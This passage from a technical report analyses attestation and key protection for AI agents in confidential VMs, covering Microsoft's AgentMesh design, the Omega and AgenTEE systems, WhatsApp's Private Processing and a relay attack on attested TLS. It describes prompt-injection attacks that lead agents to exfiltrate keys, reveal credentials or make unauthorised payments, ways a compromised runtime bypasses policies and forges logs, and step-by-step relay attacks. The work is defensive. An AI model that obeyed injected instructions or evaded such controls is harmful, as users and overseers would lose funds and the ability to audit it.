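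If this reading is right, guest data enters the evidence indirectly. AMD's signature covers REPORT_DATA, REPORT_DATA commits to Azure's HCLAkPub key, and the virtual TPM uses that key to sign a statement containing the guest's nonce. An agent could use ADR 0010's hash in place of the nonce. A verifier would then also have to check the commitment to the key and the virtual TPM's signature, and trust the paravisor to hold the key properly. A verifier that compared REPORT_DATA directly with the hash would reject every genuine agent on such a guest.

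ADR 0010 lists Azure's instance metadata service and /dev/sev-guest as possible ways to collect evidence. Linux uses the /dev/sev-guest device to request reports from the Secure Processor. If an Azure guest has direct access to that device, the agent could fill REPORT_DATA itself.

Microsoft's test plan could easily miss such problems. The first phase is meant to be testable without confidential hardware, using simulated evidence, MAA responses and key releases. Tests on a real confidential virtual machine would run separately. A simulated Key Vault can return an Ed25519 key, and a simulated collector can put any value in REPORT_DATA, so the code could pass every first-phase test and still fail on Azure.

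### Two hundred milliseconds

Microsoft's *ADR 0003* (2026) sets a target of 200 milliseconds for the handshake, because agents perform it before any joint work and a slow handshake would delay every interaction. Slow remote lookups therefore have to happen outside the handshake or come from a cache. The target is advisory, and under Microsoft's specification a handshake fails only after 30 seconds.

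Fresh evidence conflicts with this target, unlike secure key release, which happens only once at startup. The agent cannot prepare fresh evidence in advance because its hash covers the peer's nonce. The hardware is probably fast enough, since Galanou and colleagues obtained fresh evidence in about 12 milliseconds. But if the verifier uses MAA, someone also has to send the evidence to that remote service and wait for the token, and how long this takes depends on the network and on MAA's load.

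AgentMesh avoids most of this work by caching a successful result for 15 minutes. If the purchasing agent contacts the bank's agent once a second, one check can cover 900 contacts. During that time, the bank's agent will not detect if the host disables a security fix, the purchasing agent moves to another server, or its operator revokes its identity. A peer that requires freshness bypasses the cache and needs new evidence for every contact.

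ADR 0010 lets policies set requirements for individual actions, which allows a compromise. The bank's agent could accept a cached result when the purchasing agent asks for an exchange rate, but demand fresh evidence before a large payment, when an extra second hardly matters. ADR 0010 also requires the cache to distinguish results by what the verifier demanded, so that a handshake with an ordinary software key cannot later count as an attested one.

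Microsoft's draft of the handshake specification, dated May 17, 2026, three weeks after ADR 0010, has no field for attestation evidence in the challenge or the response. ADR 0010 leaves that extension to its second phase.

### Why a silent fallback would defeat the design

Attestation and key release can fail without any tampering, for example because MAA is down or the release policy doesn't list the latest firmware version. ADR 0010 prohibits an agent configured to require a TEE from silently switching to a local keystore when this happens, even though developers may want the agent to keep running. The ADR includes the local keystore for backward compatibility.

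A hostile host controls the guest's network, so it can make attestation fail at any time by dropping packets to MAA. If the agent then loaded a key from disk, the host could copy that key and defeat the keystore without breaking any of its protections.

Even if the fallback never ran, it would put the agent's signing key at risk. AgentMesh's registry expects one public key for each DID, so the handshake would fail unless the local key were the same as the released one. The fallback would therefore work only if a software copy of the agent's real signing key were always on the disk, where an attacker could steal it at any time.

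ADR 0010 therefore requires the first version to fail closed, so the agent gets no access when a required attestation fails. This reduces availability, since a host or an Azure outage can now stop the agent from working. The host gains little new power from this, because SEV-SNP never guaranteed that a guest would run, but an operator who depends on the agent has to plan for more services that can fail.

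Permissive defaults can be less obvious. Under the heading "Fail closed", Microsoft's specification says that a failed lookup of an agent's trust score, AgentMesh's rating of its conduct from 0 to 1,000, returns the default of 500. That is also the score at which the specification suggests permitting actions generally.

Trust scores are a poor way to convey attestation. Under ADR 0010, a TEE adds a bonus to an agent's score, so an agent on an unprotected laptop with a slightly better record could reach the same total. A bank that cares where the key is kept therefore has to require the attestation claim itself. It also has to enforce this requirement on its own systems, because software run by a thief won't enforce it.

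### Key theft and key misuse

An attacker who wants the bank to pay a false invoice from the purchasing agent's account could copy the signing key from the host and sign the payment request on another computer. A key released to the guest or generated inside it can't be copied this way as long as the processor keeps the host out of the guest's memory.

The attacker could also send the company an invoice with hidden instructions. If the agent reads the invoice and follows them, it signs the payment request with its own key, in the approved guest, in response to a fresh challenge, so every check in ADR 0010 succeeds. The conference slides *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026) list a case from June 2026 in which a financial AI agent was hijacked through the memo of a one-cent bank transfer.

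Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) uses a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security organization. The list separates goal hijacking and tool misuse from identity abuse. A keystore addresses only part of identity abuse. For goal hijacking and tool misuse, the toolkit relies mainly on classifying the agent's intentions and restricting its tools. An example policy in mosiddi's Microsoft post *Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) limits an agent to 100 calls a minute and requires two approvals before it deletes anything.

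These controls run as ordinary software beside the agent. The toolkit team acknowledges in its abstract for the Confidential Computing Summit that an attacker who compromises the agent's runtime can bypass the policies, steal the credentials and forge the logs. Putting the whole runtime in a TEE would not prevent this, because the agent and its controls would both be inside it.

A stronger design would keep the signing key in a small separate program that applies its own rules before it signs. If this program refused to sign more than $5,000 in payments a day, a manipulated agent could lose at most that amount each day, but a thief with a copy of the key could ignore the limit. According to IPTF, this design can fail if a bug in the rules permits overly broad signatures while attestation still looks valid, or if the host resets the day's total by restoring an older saved state.

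Secure key release makes it harder to control signing from outside the guest. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, the approved guest receives the raw key material. Key Vault does not track how the guest uses the key after that. A key service that kept the key and made each signature itself could count and log signatures and stop signing immediately, but every handshake would then require a call to that service.

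Keeping the key inside the guest still limits the damage from a manipulated agent. The attacker can misuse the key only while the agent is running, so the operator can stop the misuse by shutting down the guest. If the key were stolen, the operator would have to replace it and make sure every peer learned of the change. This protection fails if an intruder takes over the guest's kernel, because the intruder can then copy the key from the agent's memory.

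### Trust in Azure's verifier and key service

A customer who rents an SEV-SNP guest should not have to trust the cloud provider. Under ADR 0010's first version, the customer still has to trust Microsoft, which runs the host, wrote the paravisor, operates the service that judges the evidence (MAA) and stores the key. Key Vault relies on MAA's token to establish whether a guest is compliant and never checks AMD's signature. Anyone who could make MAA sign a false token could therefore pass off an unprotected machine as an approved guest and specify their own encryption key. They would also need an access token for the vault, which Microsoft's identity service issues.

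An operator can reduce this dependence. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar*, Key Vault may work with other attestation services if they issue tokens in the expected format, support OpenID Connect and use a certificate that chains to the certificate authority DigiCert. An independent auditor could therefore run the verifier, although Key Vault would still hold the key and apply the policy. If the guest generates its own key, the operator does not need Key Vault, and a peer that checks AMD's certificate chain directly does not need MAA either. On Azure, that peer would still have to trust the paravisor if the paravisor fills REPORT_DATA.

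Anyone who controls the agent's registry can replace the purchasing agent's public key, whatever the key's origin. Peers will then accept signatures from the new key's owner. In IPTF's threat model, compromising either the verifier or the registry lets in signing keys that nobody approved.

The agent's operator matters to the bank as much as Microsoft does, because the operator owns the vault, writes the release policy and chooses which attestation service to trust. The operator could give the bank Key Vault's response to a release request as evidence. Key Vault signs the response, which includes the release policy and the setting that shows whether the policy can change. But if Key Vault released only an RSA key that unlocks the Ed25519 signing key, the response would describe the RSA key, and the bank would still have to find out who generated the signing key and whether a copy exists outside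 the guest.

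## Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Omega, a research system from December 2025, runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 GPU. It puts barriers inside the virtual machine so that a hijacked agent can't switch off its own controls or read another agent's data. It also records what the agents do.

The agents share a guest mainly because each confidential virtual machine has to boot its own operating system and keep it in memory. Agents in separate guests also can't exchange data through private shared memory, because each guest has its own encryption key.

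However, parties whose software shares a guest may not trust one another. Suppose the purchasing agent runs beside a market-analysis agent from another vendor. A third company trained the model both agents use, and a fourth supplied a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that specializes a model for a task. None of these parties can tell from the launch measurement whose software will handle their data.

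### Barriers inside the guest

A small trusted monitor, built on the COCONUT SVSM, runs at VMPL 0 and contains a virtual TPM. A platform layer based on Linux controls memory, storage, the network and the GPU. On top of it, an orchestrator starts agents and passes messages between them. Each agent runs at VMPL 2 in a "trustlet", a sandbox with its own address space and no direct access to the network or the disk. The model runs in its own trustlet, so agents can query it but can't read its weights.

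The processor enforces the boundary between privilege levels, so a hijacked agent can't read the memory of the monitor or the platform layer. But all the agents run at the same level, and only the page tables that the platform layer sets up keep them apart. A serious bug in that layer could expose every agent to the others.

*The Road to Trust* (2024) uses the privilege levels in the opposite way to Omega. Its protected programs run at a higher level than the guest's operating system, so a compromised kernel can't read them. Omega doesn't protect its agents from the platform layer, because its developers consider the agents more likely than that layer to cause trouble.

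The developers tested a prototype that lacks both the VMPL barrier and the measured boot that the attestation protocol relies on. They estimated the barrier's overhead separately.

### Differential attestation

Omega measures each component once, when it loads, and afterwards measures only what is new. Its developers call this differential attestation. It works as follows:

1. The Secure Processor measures the monitor at launch. The monitor then loads the guest's firmware, which loads the platform layer. Omega records a digest of each in the virtual TPM and continues booting only if the digests match reference values stored in the monitor.
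2. A user sends a nonce. Omega generates a key pair for a key exchange and requests an attestation report. REPORT_DATA covers the nonce, a hash of the public key and a hash of the GPU's own attestation report.
3. The user checks both reports and the virtual TPM's measurements, then completes the key exchange. The resulting key encrypts all the user's later requests, so the user does this only once.
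4. The user sends a task with a policy and a new nonce. If the application hasn't run before, Omega fetches its code, model, adapters and built-in policy from a registry, measures them and keeps the digests in protected memory.
5. When the task is finished, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these digests with the stored ones and the nonce in a differential attestation report.

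In the developers' tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model, 1.6 for the agent and about 0.2 for the user's input and output. Attestation would therefore take about 26 seconds for a first request, and about 0.2 seconds for a repeat request if Omega reused the stored digests.

The user can thus connect a result to a particular agent, model and policy, which a launch measurement alone doesn't allow. According to Forough and colleagues, agents also include a digest of their full software configuration in messages to other agents, so each can check the other before cooperating. The companies that supply models and agents depend on the registry, which could withhold their files from anything but a genuine Omega guest. In each case, AMD's signature directly covers only the monitor. The evidence about an agent or model comes from Omega's own software, and an intruder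 who controlled that software could report false digests.

The developers analyzed the protocol with Tamarin, the tool that Paradžik and colleagues applied to AMD's interface. They proved that if a user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the requested configuration, and that an attacker on the network learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the hardware reports are sound and that the connection to the registry is secure, and it does not cover Omega's code.

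### Extending the evidence to the GPU

An SEV-SNP report doesn't cover the GPU, where most of the model's computation runs. Each Nvidia GPU has a secret fused into the chip. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, and a chain of five certificates links that key to a root certificate. Software in the guest checks the chain and the signature, then compares the reported measurements with reference values. This identifies the GPU and its firmware but not the model, so Omega has to measure the weights itself.

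The guest and the GPU then authenticate each other, agree on session keys and encrypt all data between them. The GPU rejects requests from outside this channel, including those from the host. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections that join several GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, adds both protections. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the GPU's report together with one from an Intel TDX guest.

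Without the hash of the GPU's report in REPORT_DATA, an attacker could send the user a genuine report from Omega's guest with a genuine report from an unrelated GPU. The hash shows that software in the guest received this GPU report, but the user must still rely on the measured code to send prompts only to that GPU. Because Omega attests the GPU while the guest is starting, the user's nonce proves that the guest's report is fresh, but not that the GPU's report is.

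### One tool call, from request to log

Omega's agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside services. Suppose a user asks the purchasing agent to buy one guitar. The user's policy permits the agent to use one shop's server and to call the function buy_item at most once.

1. The user sends the task and the policy over the encrypted channel. Omega translates the policy into rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing open-source policy engine.
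2. The orchestrator wakes the agent, which sends a prompt to the model. The model's answer contains a request to call buy_item.
3. The agent passes the request to the orchestrator, because it has no network access of its own.
4. The policy engine extracts the server, function and arguments from the request and checks them against the rules. If a rule forbids the call, the agent receives an error message and can try something else.
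5. The orchestrator hands a permitted call to the platform layer, which sends it to the shop. The shop's reply returns to the agent by the same route.
6. Omega records the call and the policy decision in the guest's protected memory, and later appends them to the application's log with other entries.
7. When the task is finished, Omega sends the user the result, the relevant part of the log and the differential attestation report.

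The policy engine runs outside the agent's sandbox, so the agent can't inspect or change the rules. It also covers messages between agents, but it doesn't restrict what an agent asks its model. The developers reasoned that a bad plan does harm only when the agent acts on it.

A measured policy can still be flawed. If the user misspelled buy_item in the policy condition that counts calls, the engine would probably find no earlier purchases and permit a second guitar. The attestation report would still be valid, because it contains a digest of the policy as the user wrote it.

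Omega stores its logs and the agents' long-term memory on an untrusted disk. It encrypts each memory entry and numbers it with a trusted counter that can only increase, so if the host restores an old copy of an agent's budget, the agent's next read will reveal it. This protection requires a counter that the host can't reset.

### Performance against separate machines

The developers ran Omega on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100. In the main test, agents using an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 carried out tasks on realistic websites from the WebArena benchmark. The developers left out two of the benchmark's six sites for technical reasons. They compared Omega with setups that gave each agent its own container, ordinary virtual machine or confidential virtual machine, with one model service shared by all agents.

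| Omega compared with | Memory use | Startup of an agent | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 1.54 GiB more | 3.3 times slower | 36 percent longer |
| Ordinary virtual machines | About 18 percent as much | 65 times faster | 7 percent longer |
| Confidential virtual machines | About 9 percent as much | 181 times faster | 5 to 20 percent shorter |

An ordinary virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to start, which implies roughly 18 seconds for a confidential one and a tenth of a second for an agent in Omega. The memory figures come from agents running an idle loop, so the gap would probably be smaller for busy agents. The times per turn exclude the measurements for differential attestation.

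Adding the missing VMPL barrier should slow tasks very little. The developers measured a round trip between privilege levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the switches would lengthen a task by at most 0.03 percent.

The tests don't show how many working agents fit on one machine. To study larger deployments, the developers simulated 64 servers and 10,000 agents, using 12 hours of request records from Azure. They assumed each server could keep 500 agents ready to run. In the simulation, the longest scheduling delays were about one-twentieth as long as with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent.

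### The attacks that Omega blocked

For the security test, the developers adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on MCP. They wrote five attacks that each put malicious instructions into the agent's context, and a policy to counter each attack. Every attack used 20 user prompts and simulated tools, and the success rates are averages over 10 runs with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

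| Attack | Example | Success without a policy | Success with a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email a file of secret keys to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated tool call | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Access violation | Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Reveal the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Disrupted task | Add $1,000 to a transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user rejects it |

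These results show that the policy engine enforces its rules. They are weaker evidence of protection against attacks that nobody anticipated, since the same people wrote the attacks and the matching policies. The last result also depends on the user reading the confirmation request and noticing that $125 has become $1,125.

Blocking an attack didn't always mean the agent completed its task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99 percent of prompts in normal conditions, 71.2 percent under attack, and 81 percent under attack with the policy on. For the smallest of the three models tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 76, 18.3 and 27.3 percent.

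Omega's developers excluded impersonation from this evaluation because they consider Omega immune to it by design. Forough and colleagues mistakenly write that the evaluation showed how easily attackers can impersonate tool servers without attestation.

### What the log adds to the measurements

An auditor can use a measurement to identify which software could act, and Omega's log to see what that software did. A regulator could use the log to check whether the purchasing agent had stayed within its spending limit. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of tying each entry in an agent's log to an attested environment and proving that someone with authority approved the action. Omega partly achieves the first goal, but for the second it can show only that the action complied with the policy.

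To convince a bank, the evidence also needs a signature that the bank can check. A record protected only by the key the user shares with Omega wouldn't be enough, because the user could have produced it. The log may also be incomplete, because Omega writes entries in batches. If the host shuts down the guest just after a payment, the entry for that payment may be lost.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with traces of its reasoning, such as rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced it. Omega logs model calls, tool calls, policy decisions and results, but its developers don't list reasoning traces among the logged items. An auditor can see from these logs that the agent called a certain model and then tried to buy a second guitar, but not whether the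 model misread the request or followed an instruction hidden on a web page.

The log also doesn't show whether a remote tool told the truth. If the shop replies that it has shipped the guitar, Omega can prove that it received this reply, but the guitar may still be in the warehouse. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that outside sources sign the facts used in a decision. A third party could then check the signatures, apply the policy again and confirm the decision. The shop could still sign a false statement, but it couldn't later deny having made it.

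*Proof of Execution* (2026) also treats a TEE's integrity and an agent's compliance with its authorized scope as separate claims, and it aims for records complete enough to replay the execution.

### Prompt injection and other remaining threats

Forough and colleagues sort the adversaries of agents into four classes:

| Adversary | What a TEE can help protect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
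| Outsider who plants malicious content | Secrecy of data inside the TEE | Whether the agent obeys the content |
| Another customer on the same server | Memory, against direct reading | Leaks through timing and caches |
| Operator of the infrastructure | Prompts, weights, credentials and running code | Availability, and data that leaves the TEE |
| Compromised agent | Identity of the sender and the channel | Honesty of a correctly identified agent |

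Of the seven systems compared, Omega has the broadest coverage. Its protection is rated as direct for inputs, models, execution, tool calls and message authenticity, and as partial for memory secrecy, data origin and freshness, and side channels.

Prompt injection is the most serious gap in this approach. In an ordinary web service, fixed code determines how incoming data is handled, but in an agent the model determines this, and it receives both instructions and data as text. An injected instruction can therefore redirect the agent without breaking any encryption or login.

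Omega's policy engine stopped the prompt injection attacks, and it would have stopped them on an unprotected server too. SEV-SNP keeps the host from disabling the engine or reading its data, and attestation lets the user confirm that the engine is there. The engine will still allow an injected instruction that stays within the policy, such as one to pay a fraudulent supplier an amount below the limit.

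Omega's developers also list model attestation as their defense against backdoors in models. Attestation detects when somebody swaps the approved model for another but, like any measurement, it doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the approved model.

Chains of agents on different machines also remain an open problem. If the purchasing agent has checked a shipping agent, which has checked a customs agent, the user still can't conclude that the customs agent is trustworthy. Even valid evidence from every machine wouldn't show that the final action matched the user's original request. Omega avoids part of this problem by keeping cooperating agents in one guest, but the problem returns when an agent contacts a service outside that guest.

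### AgenTEE's separate machines

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for phones and other personal devices, using Arm's CCA to put the agent's runtime, the model and each outside company's application into separate confidential virtual machines. Each owner checks the attestation of its own machine before sending it any secrets. The machines then communicate through memory that the host can't read. Unlike in Omega, no owner has to trust an orchestrator that belongs to somebody else, but they all have to trust Arm's hardware and firmware.

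AMD's processors don't support this layout because guests can't share private memory. The survey presents shared memory as a strength of Arm's design, and its three authors also worked on AgenTEE.

In tests with two agents and two small models, AgenTEE took at most 5.14 percent longer than ordinary processes on the same device. Abdollahi and colleagues had no commercial hardware with CCA, so they used a prototype on a small development board, where one chatbot query took almost five minutes. The percentage is therefore only a rough guide to the overhead on future devices. AgenTEE has no equivalent of Omega's policy engine or action log, so an owner can verify which software is running but gets no record of what the agent did.

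## WhatsApp's Private Processing and the diverted connection

A user of Omega checks an attestation report and then encrypts every request to the guest that produced the report. This protects the request only if the encrypted connection ends in that guest. Private Processing, a service from WhatsApp's owner Meta, relies on the same assumption on ordinary people's phones, and research published in 2026 describes how the assumption can fail.

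WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers can't read them. But a model that summarizes unread messages may be too large to run on a phone, in which case a server has to see the text. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes how confidential virtual machines do this work on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and Nvidia H100 GPUs. One virtual machine, the orchestrator, receives the phone's request and passes it to others that run the models. The virtual machines attest themselves to each other and to the phone. They store no messages, so the phone resends the earlier part of a conversation with each request.

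Meta also tries to keep its own staff from choosing which machine serves which user. The phone presents an anonymous credential and connects through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Meta. A load balancer then picks a guest without knowing who the user is. Someone who had broken into one guest would therefore find it hard to route a particular person's messages to it.

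### What the phone checks

The phone and the guest use RA-TLS, a form of the TLS protocol in which the server's certificate includes attestation evidence:

1. The phone sends a nonce in its first message.
2. A measured program in the guest, the attestation agent, generates a new key pair for this request.
3. The agent collects the nonce, AMD's certificates and proofs that Meta has published the guest's software. It puts digests of this bundle and of the new public key in REPORT_DATA and obtains an attestation report.
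4. The agent places the report and the bundle in a certificate, signs the certificate with the new private key and sends it to the phone.
5. The phone checks the report's signature up to AMD's root key. It also checks the nonce, the public key, the guest's policy, the firmware version and the proofs of publication, and sends the message only if everything passes.

As in Contrast, the launch measurement covers only the first layers, and each measured layer checks the next, up to the application's containers. The guest also checks the GPU's attestation and shuts down if that check fails.

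The WhatsApp app contains its own copy of AMD's root key and the minimum firmware versions, but the app also comes from Meta. A user who distrusts Meta needs someone independent to confirm that the app checks against them.

### A public log in place of a manifest

A bank can rebuild a Contrast manifest and compare it with the operator's, but a phone's owner can't review a guest image. Meta instead submits the digest of each new image to a log that Cloudflare runs, and phones accept only images whose digests Cloudflare has signed. Meta could still release a malicious image, but its digest would remain in a record that outsiders can read.

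The signatures on guest images expire after weeks, and those on models after months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours, and the signature on each list is valid for a day. An operator therefore can't keep running an old image with a known flaw indefinitely.

Eligible researchers can examine the binaries, though coordinated disclosure sometimes delays access, typically by no more than 90 days. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private, so readers of the log can see that Meta changed a model but not how the new one behaves. The log also lacks the tree of hashes that many transparency logs use to make later changes detectable, so readers have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it.

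### Two audits

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Meta fixed 16 before launch and partly fixed 4. It did not fix the other 8, all low or informational, and gave its reasons for each.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of the findings. In each case below, a phone could have accepted the evidence while an attacker read its messages.

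| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The guest loaded environment variables after measurement | Make the guest load malicious code at startup | Restrict the characters allowed and reject dangerous variables |
| The measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware | Invent a device with access to the guest's memory | Check the tables in a measured bootloader |
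| The phone believed the firmware version in the report | Run old, compromised firmware that reported a newer version | Compare the version with AMD's certificate |
| The report contained no nonce | Replay a stolen report and its TLS keys indefinitely | Include a random value from the phone |

The third flaw was a missing verification step that Asad and colleagues describe. The fourth would have given a thief lasting access after a single theft, because the thief could have run a fake server anywhere and shown every phone one old attestation report.

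In a separate audit, NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service's source code and found no way to use messages for anything but their intended purpose. It noted that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and Nvidia's technology, which it described as relatively recent and with an imperfect record. In its view, outsiders could verify the system completely only if Meta published the source of every file and program and attestation covered them all, a condition that Meta's private models do not meet.

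### The phone, Oslo and Lima

In a TLS handshake, the client and the server each generate a private value and send the other a matching public value, called a key share. Each side combines its own private value with the other's key share to compute the same secret, from which both derive the encryption keys. The server also signs the handshake with the private key that belongs to its certificate.

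RA-TLS evidence names the certificate's public key but says nothing about the secret for this particular connection. Suppose that a phone wants to reach Oslo, a genuine guest, and that an attacker runs a machine called Lima. The attacker can redirect the phone's traffic and has obtained the private key that belongs to Oslo's certificate. A relay attack then works as follows:

1. The phone sends its nonce and key share, which arrive at Lima.
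2. Lima passes the nonce to Oslo, and Oslo returns genuine, fresh evidence that names Oslo's public key.
3. Lima sends the phone this evidence with a key share of its own, and signs the handshake with Oslo's private key.
4. The phone finds a valid report, the right nonce and a valid signature. It encrypts the message with a secret that it shares with Lima.
5. Lima reads the message, forwards it to Oslo over a second connection and returns Oslo's answer.

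Although the phone checked the right machine, it sent the message to a different one. The user sees nothing unusual because the answer is still correct.

A diversion attack doesn't need Oslo's key. In this attack, Lima is a genuine TEE that runs the approved software and presents its own evidence, but the attacker has broken into it. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) point out in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that attested TLS protocols don't verify which server the client has reached. An attacker could therefore use one compromised TEE anywhere against every client that accepts the software it runs.

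A list of approved processors limits which machines an attacker can divert a connection to. Meta began publishing the identities of its authorized hosts after the audit, so an attacker would probably need a compromised machine in Meta's own fleet. But Sardar (2025) also describes diversion within a single data center, which a list can't prevent if it contains both machines.

The hardest part of the relay is getting Oslo's private key. According to *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, an attacker could extract such a key through physical access, a side channel or a transient-execution attack, which exploits work that a processor does before knowing whether it is needed. Poor randomness might also make a key guessable. AMD has acknowledged a flaw in some of its processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, though nobody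 has shown that it exposed a key in an attested TLS product.

Meta's design makes stealing the key even harder. Its attestation agent generates a new key pair for each request, and the phone's nonce prevents reuse of old evidence, so the attacker would have to extract the key while the phone was waiting for the handshake to finish. An attacker who could do that might well be able to read the messages directly from Oslo's memory. The relay is much more useful to an attacker when a server keeps one key for hours or months, because a brief leak then exposes every later connection until the key changes.

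### Seven bindings

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, which, like Tamarin, searches a model of a protocol for attacks. Four bindings use a single value: TLS's client nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, or the "early exporter", a value that TLS can derive at the start of a handshake. The other three combine the attestation nonce with the early exporter, the public key, or both.

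None of the seven stopped the relay. The nonce shows that the evidence is recent, and the public key shows which key the guest attests to, but neither shows who holds the connection's secret. The paper on these results passed peer review for the security conference ESORICS 2026.

The bindings still differ in what an attacker needs. If the evidence contains only a nonce, Lima can present Oslo's evidence with its own key, without stealing anything. *TEE Anchor* (2026) therefore calls nonce-only designs weak. It calls designs that include the server's certificate robust, because the relay then works only if a private key leaks, either the server's or the one that signs attestation reports. Cocos AI 0.8.2, Contrast and Meta's updated design all combine a nonce with the public key.

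### Which products the CVE covers

The official public record for the vulnerability CVE-2026-33697 names only Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform for AI, in versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a summary of a report by The Register, mentions the CVE together with Private Processing and Contrast, as if it covered them too. The researchers say that both have the same weakness, but this is their own analysis and not part of the CVE.

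The responses differ by product:

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack in February 2026 and replaced the design in version 0.9.0 |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved to attestation after the handshake |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's sample implementation | Archived in July |
| Contrast | Edgeless Systems published an advisory on relay attacks in July |
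| Private Processing | No advisory in the researchers' September list |

Cocos AI had no patch when the record appeared in March. *Early Attestation Considered Very Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the November draft, describes Contrast and Private Processing as the two remaining vulnerable products. Meta's October paper still describes evidence tied to a nonce and a public key.

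The researchers emphasize that the flaw's severity score is 7.5 out of 10, the same as that of Heartbleed, a notorious TLS bug from 2014. The change history in *CVE 2026 33697* (2026) includes another assessment, which assumes local access and a highly complex attack. The standard formula scores that assessment at 6.3, which seems more accurate for a relay attack that starts with a key stolen from a TEE.

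The November draft also counts 39 advisories and 20 CVEs against attestation during the handshake, but not all of them concern the relay. One advisory in the September list is about Contrast policies that failed to detect some substituted container images. Another concerns Cocos AI, which could accept SEV-SNP evidence with an empty REPORT_DATA field. That is a serious programming error, but it would be one in any protocol.

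Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the research breaks one way of binding evidence to a connection and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing product, but the distinction is sound because every attestation report in the relay is genuine.

### Proposed repairs

One fix is to attest after the handshake. The phone and the server complete an ordinary TLS handshake and derive a value from its secret. The guest then includes this value in its evidence. In the example, Oslo would attest the value from its connection with Lima, the phone would compare it with the value from its own connection, and the two wouldn't match. In its account of the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits recommended a design of this kind from an IETF draft, *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*.

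Cocos AI chose to bind the evidence to the keys that encrypt the handshake itself. Oina and Miladinovic say in *Beyond the Identity Crisis* that this resolves the company's advisory. Sardar and colleagues doubt that evidence sent during the handshake can ever be tied to the keys that later encrypt the application's data.

The IETF set up a working group, SEAT, to standardize the combination of attestation and TLS. According to Sardar (2026), who argued for creating it, SEAT is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter. The method is still in dispute. One earlier draft was withdrawn in July, but a successor would attest during the handshake and allow further attestation afterwards. Sardar and colleagues object that the attestation during the handshake still leaves out any shared secret, and that if the later attestation stops the relay, the earlier one only adds complexity.

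Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose a repair that leaves applications and TLS libraries unchanged. In their system, TLSLatch, a measured program watches the handshakes that leave the guest. Its evidence covers

b = H(role, group, Y)

where H is a hash function, "role" marks the sender as the server, "group" names the mathematical setting for the key exchange, and Y is the server's key share. A second program on the client holds back all data until it has computed b from the key share it received and found the same value in the evidence.

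A stolen certificate key is no longer enough for Lima to read a diverted connection. If Lima sends its own key share, Oslo's program won't attest it, because Oslo never sent that share. If Lima forwards Oslo's share, the evidence matches, but Lima can't decrypt anything without the matching private value.

Gu and colleagues prove this under the assumptions that evidence can't be forged, that the guest's kernel and TLS software keep each private value inside the guest, and that the client releases nothing early. The proof excludes resumed connections, which can skip a fresh key exchange. TLSLatch also can't help if the attacker copies the private value for the current connection or controls a guest that the client accepts. The gain for Meta would probably be modest, because Meta already uses a new certificate key for each request, and an attacker who can extract that short-lived key from the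 guest's memory may also be able to extract the connection's private value.

Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on processors from the Chinese company Hygon, not on AMD's. For requests of 1 kilobyte, it took 57 to 66 percent less time than a system that wraps one TLS connection inside another. An optional batch mode lets data flow immediately and checks many connections afterwards, so it can detect that a message was diverted but can't prevent it.

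### Microsoft's report-data hash against the relay

The hash in ADR 0010 covers the agent's DID, a challenge ID, a nonce and the agent's public key. It includes the same two values as Contrast's binding but nothing from the connection. Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Oslo and the bank's agent takes the phone's place.

The hash doesn't stop the relay if the attacker has a copy of the agent's signing key. The copied key also stays useful longer than one of Meta's would, because AgentMesh by default replaces keys only once a day. If a key service has released the same key to 20 guests, a leak from any one of them lets Lima use evidence from the other 19.

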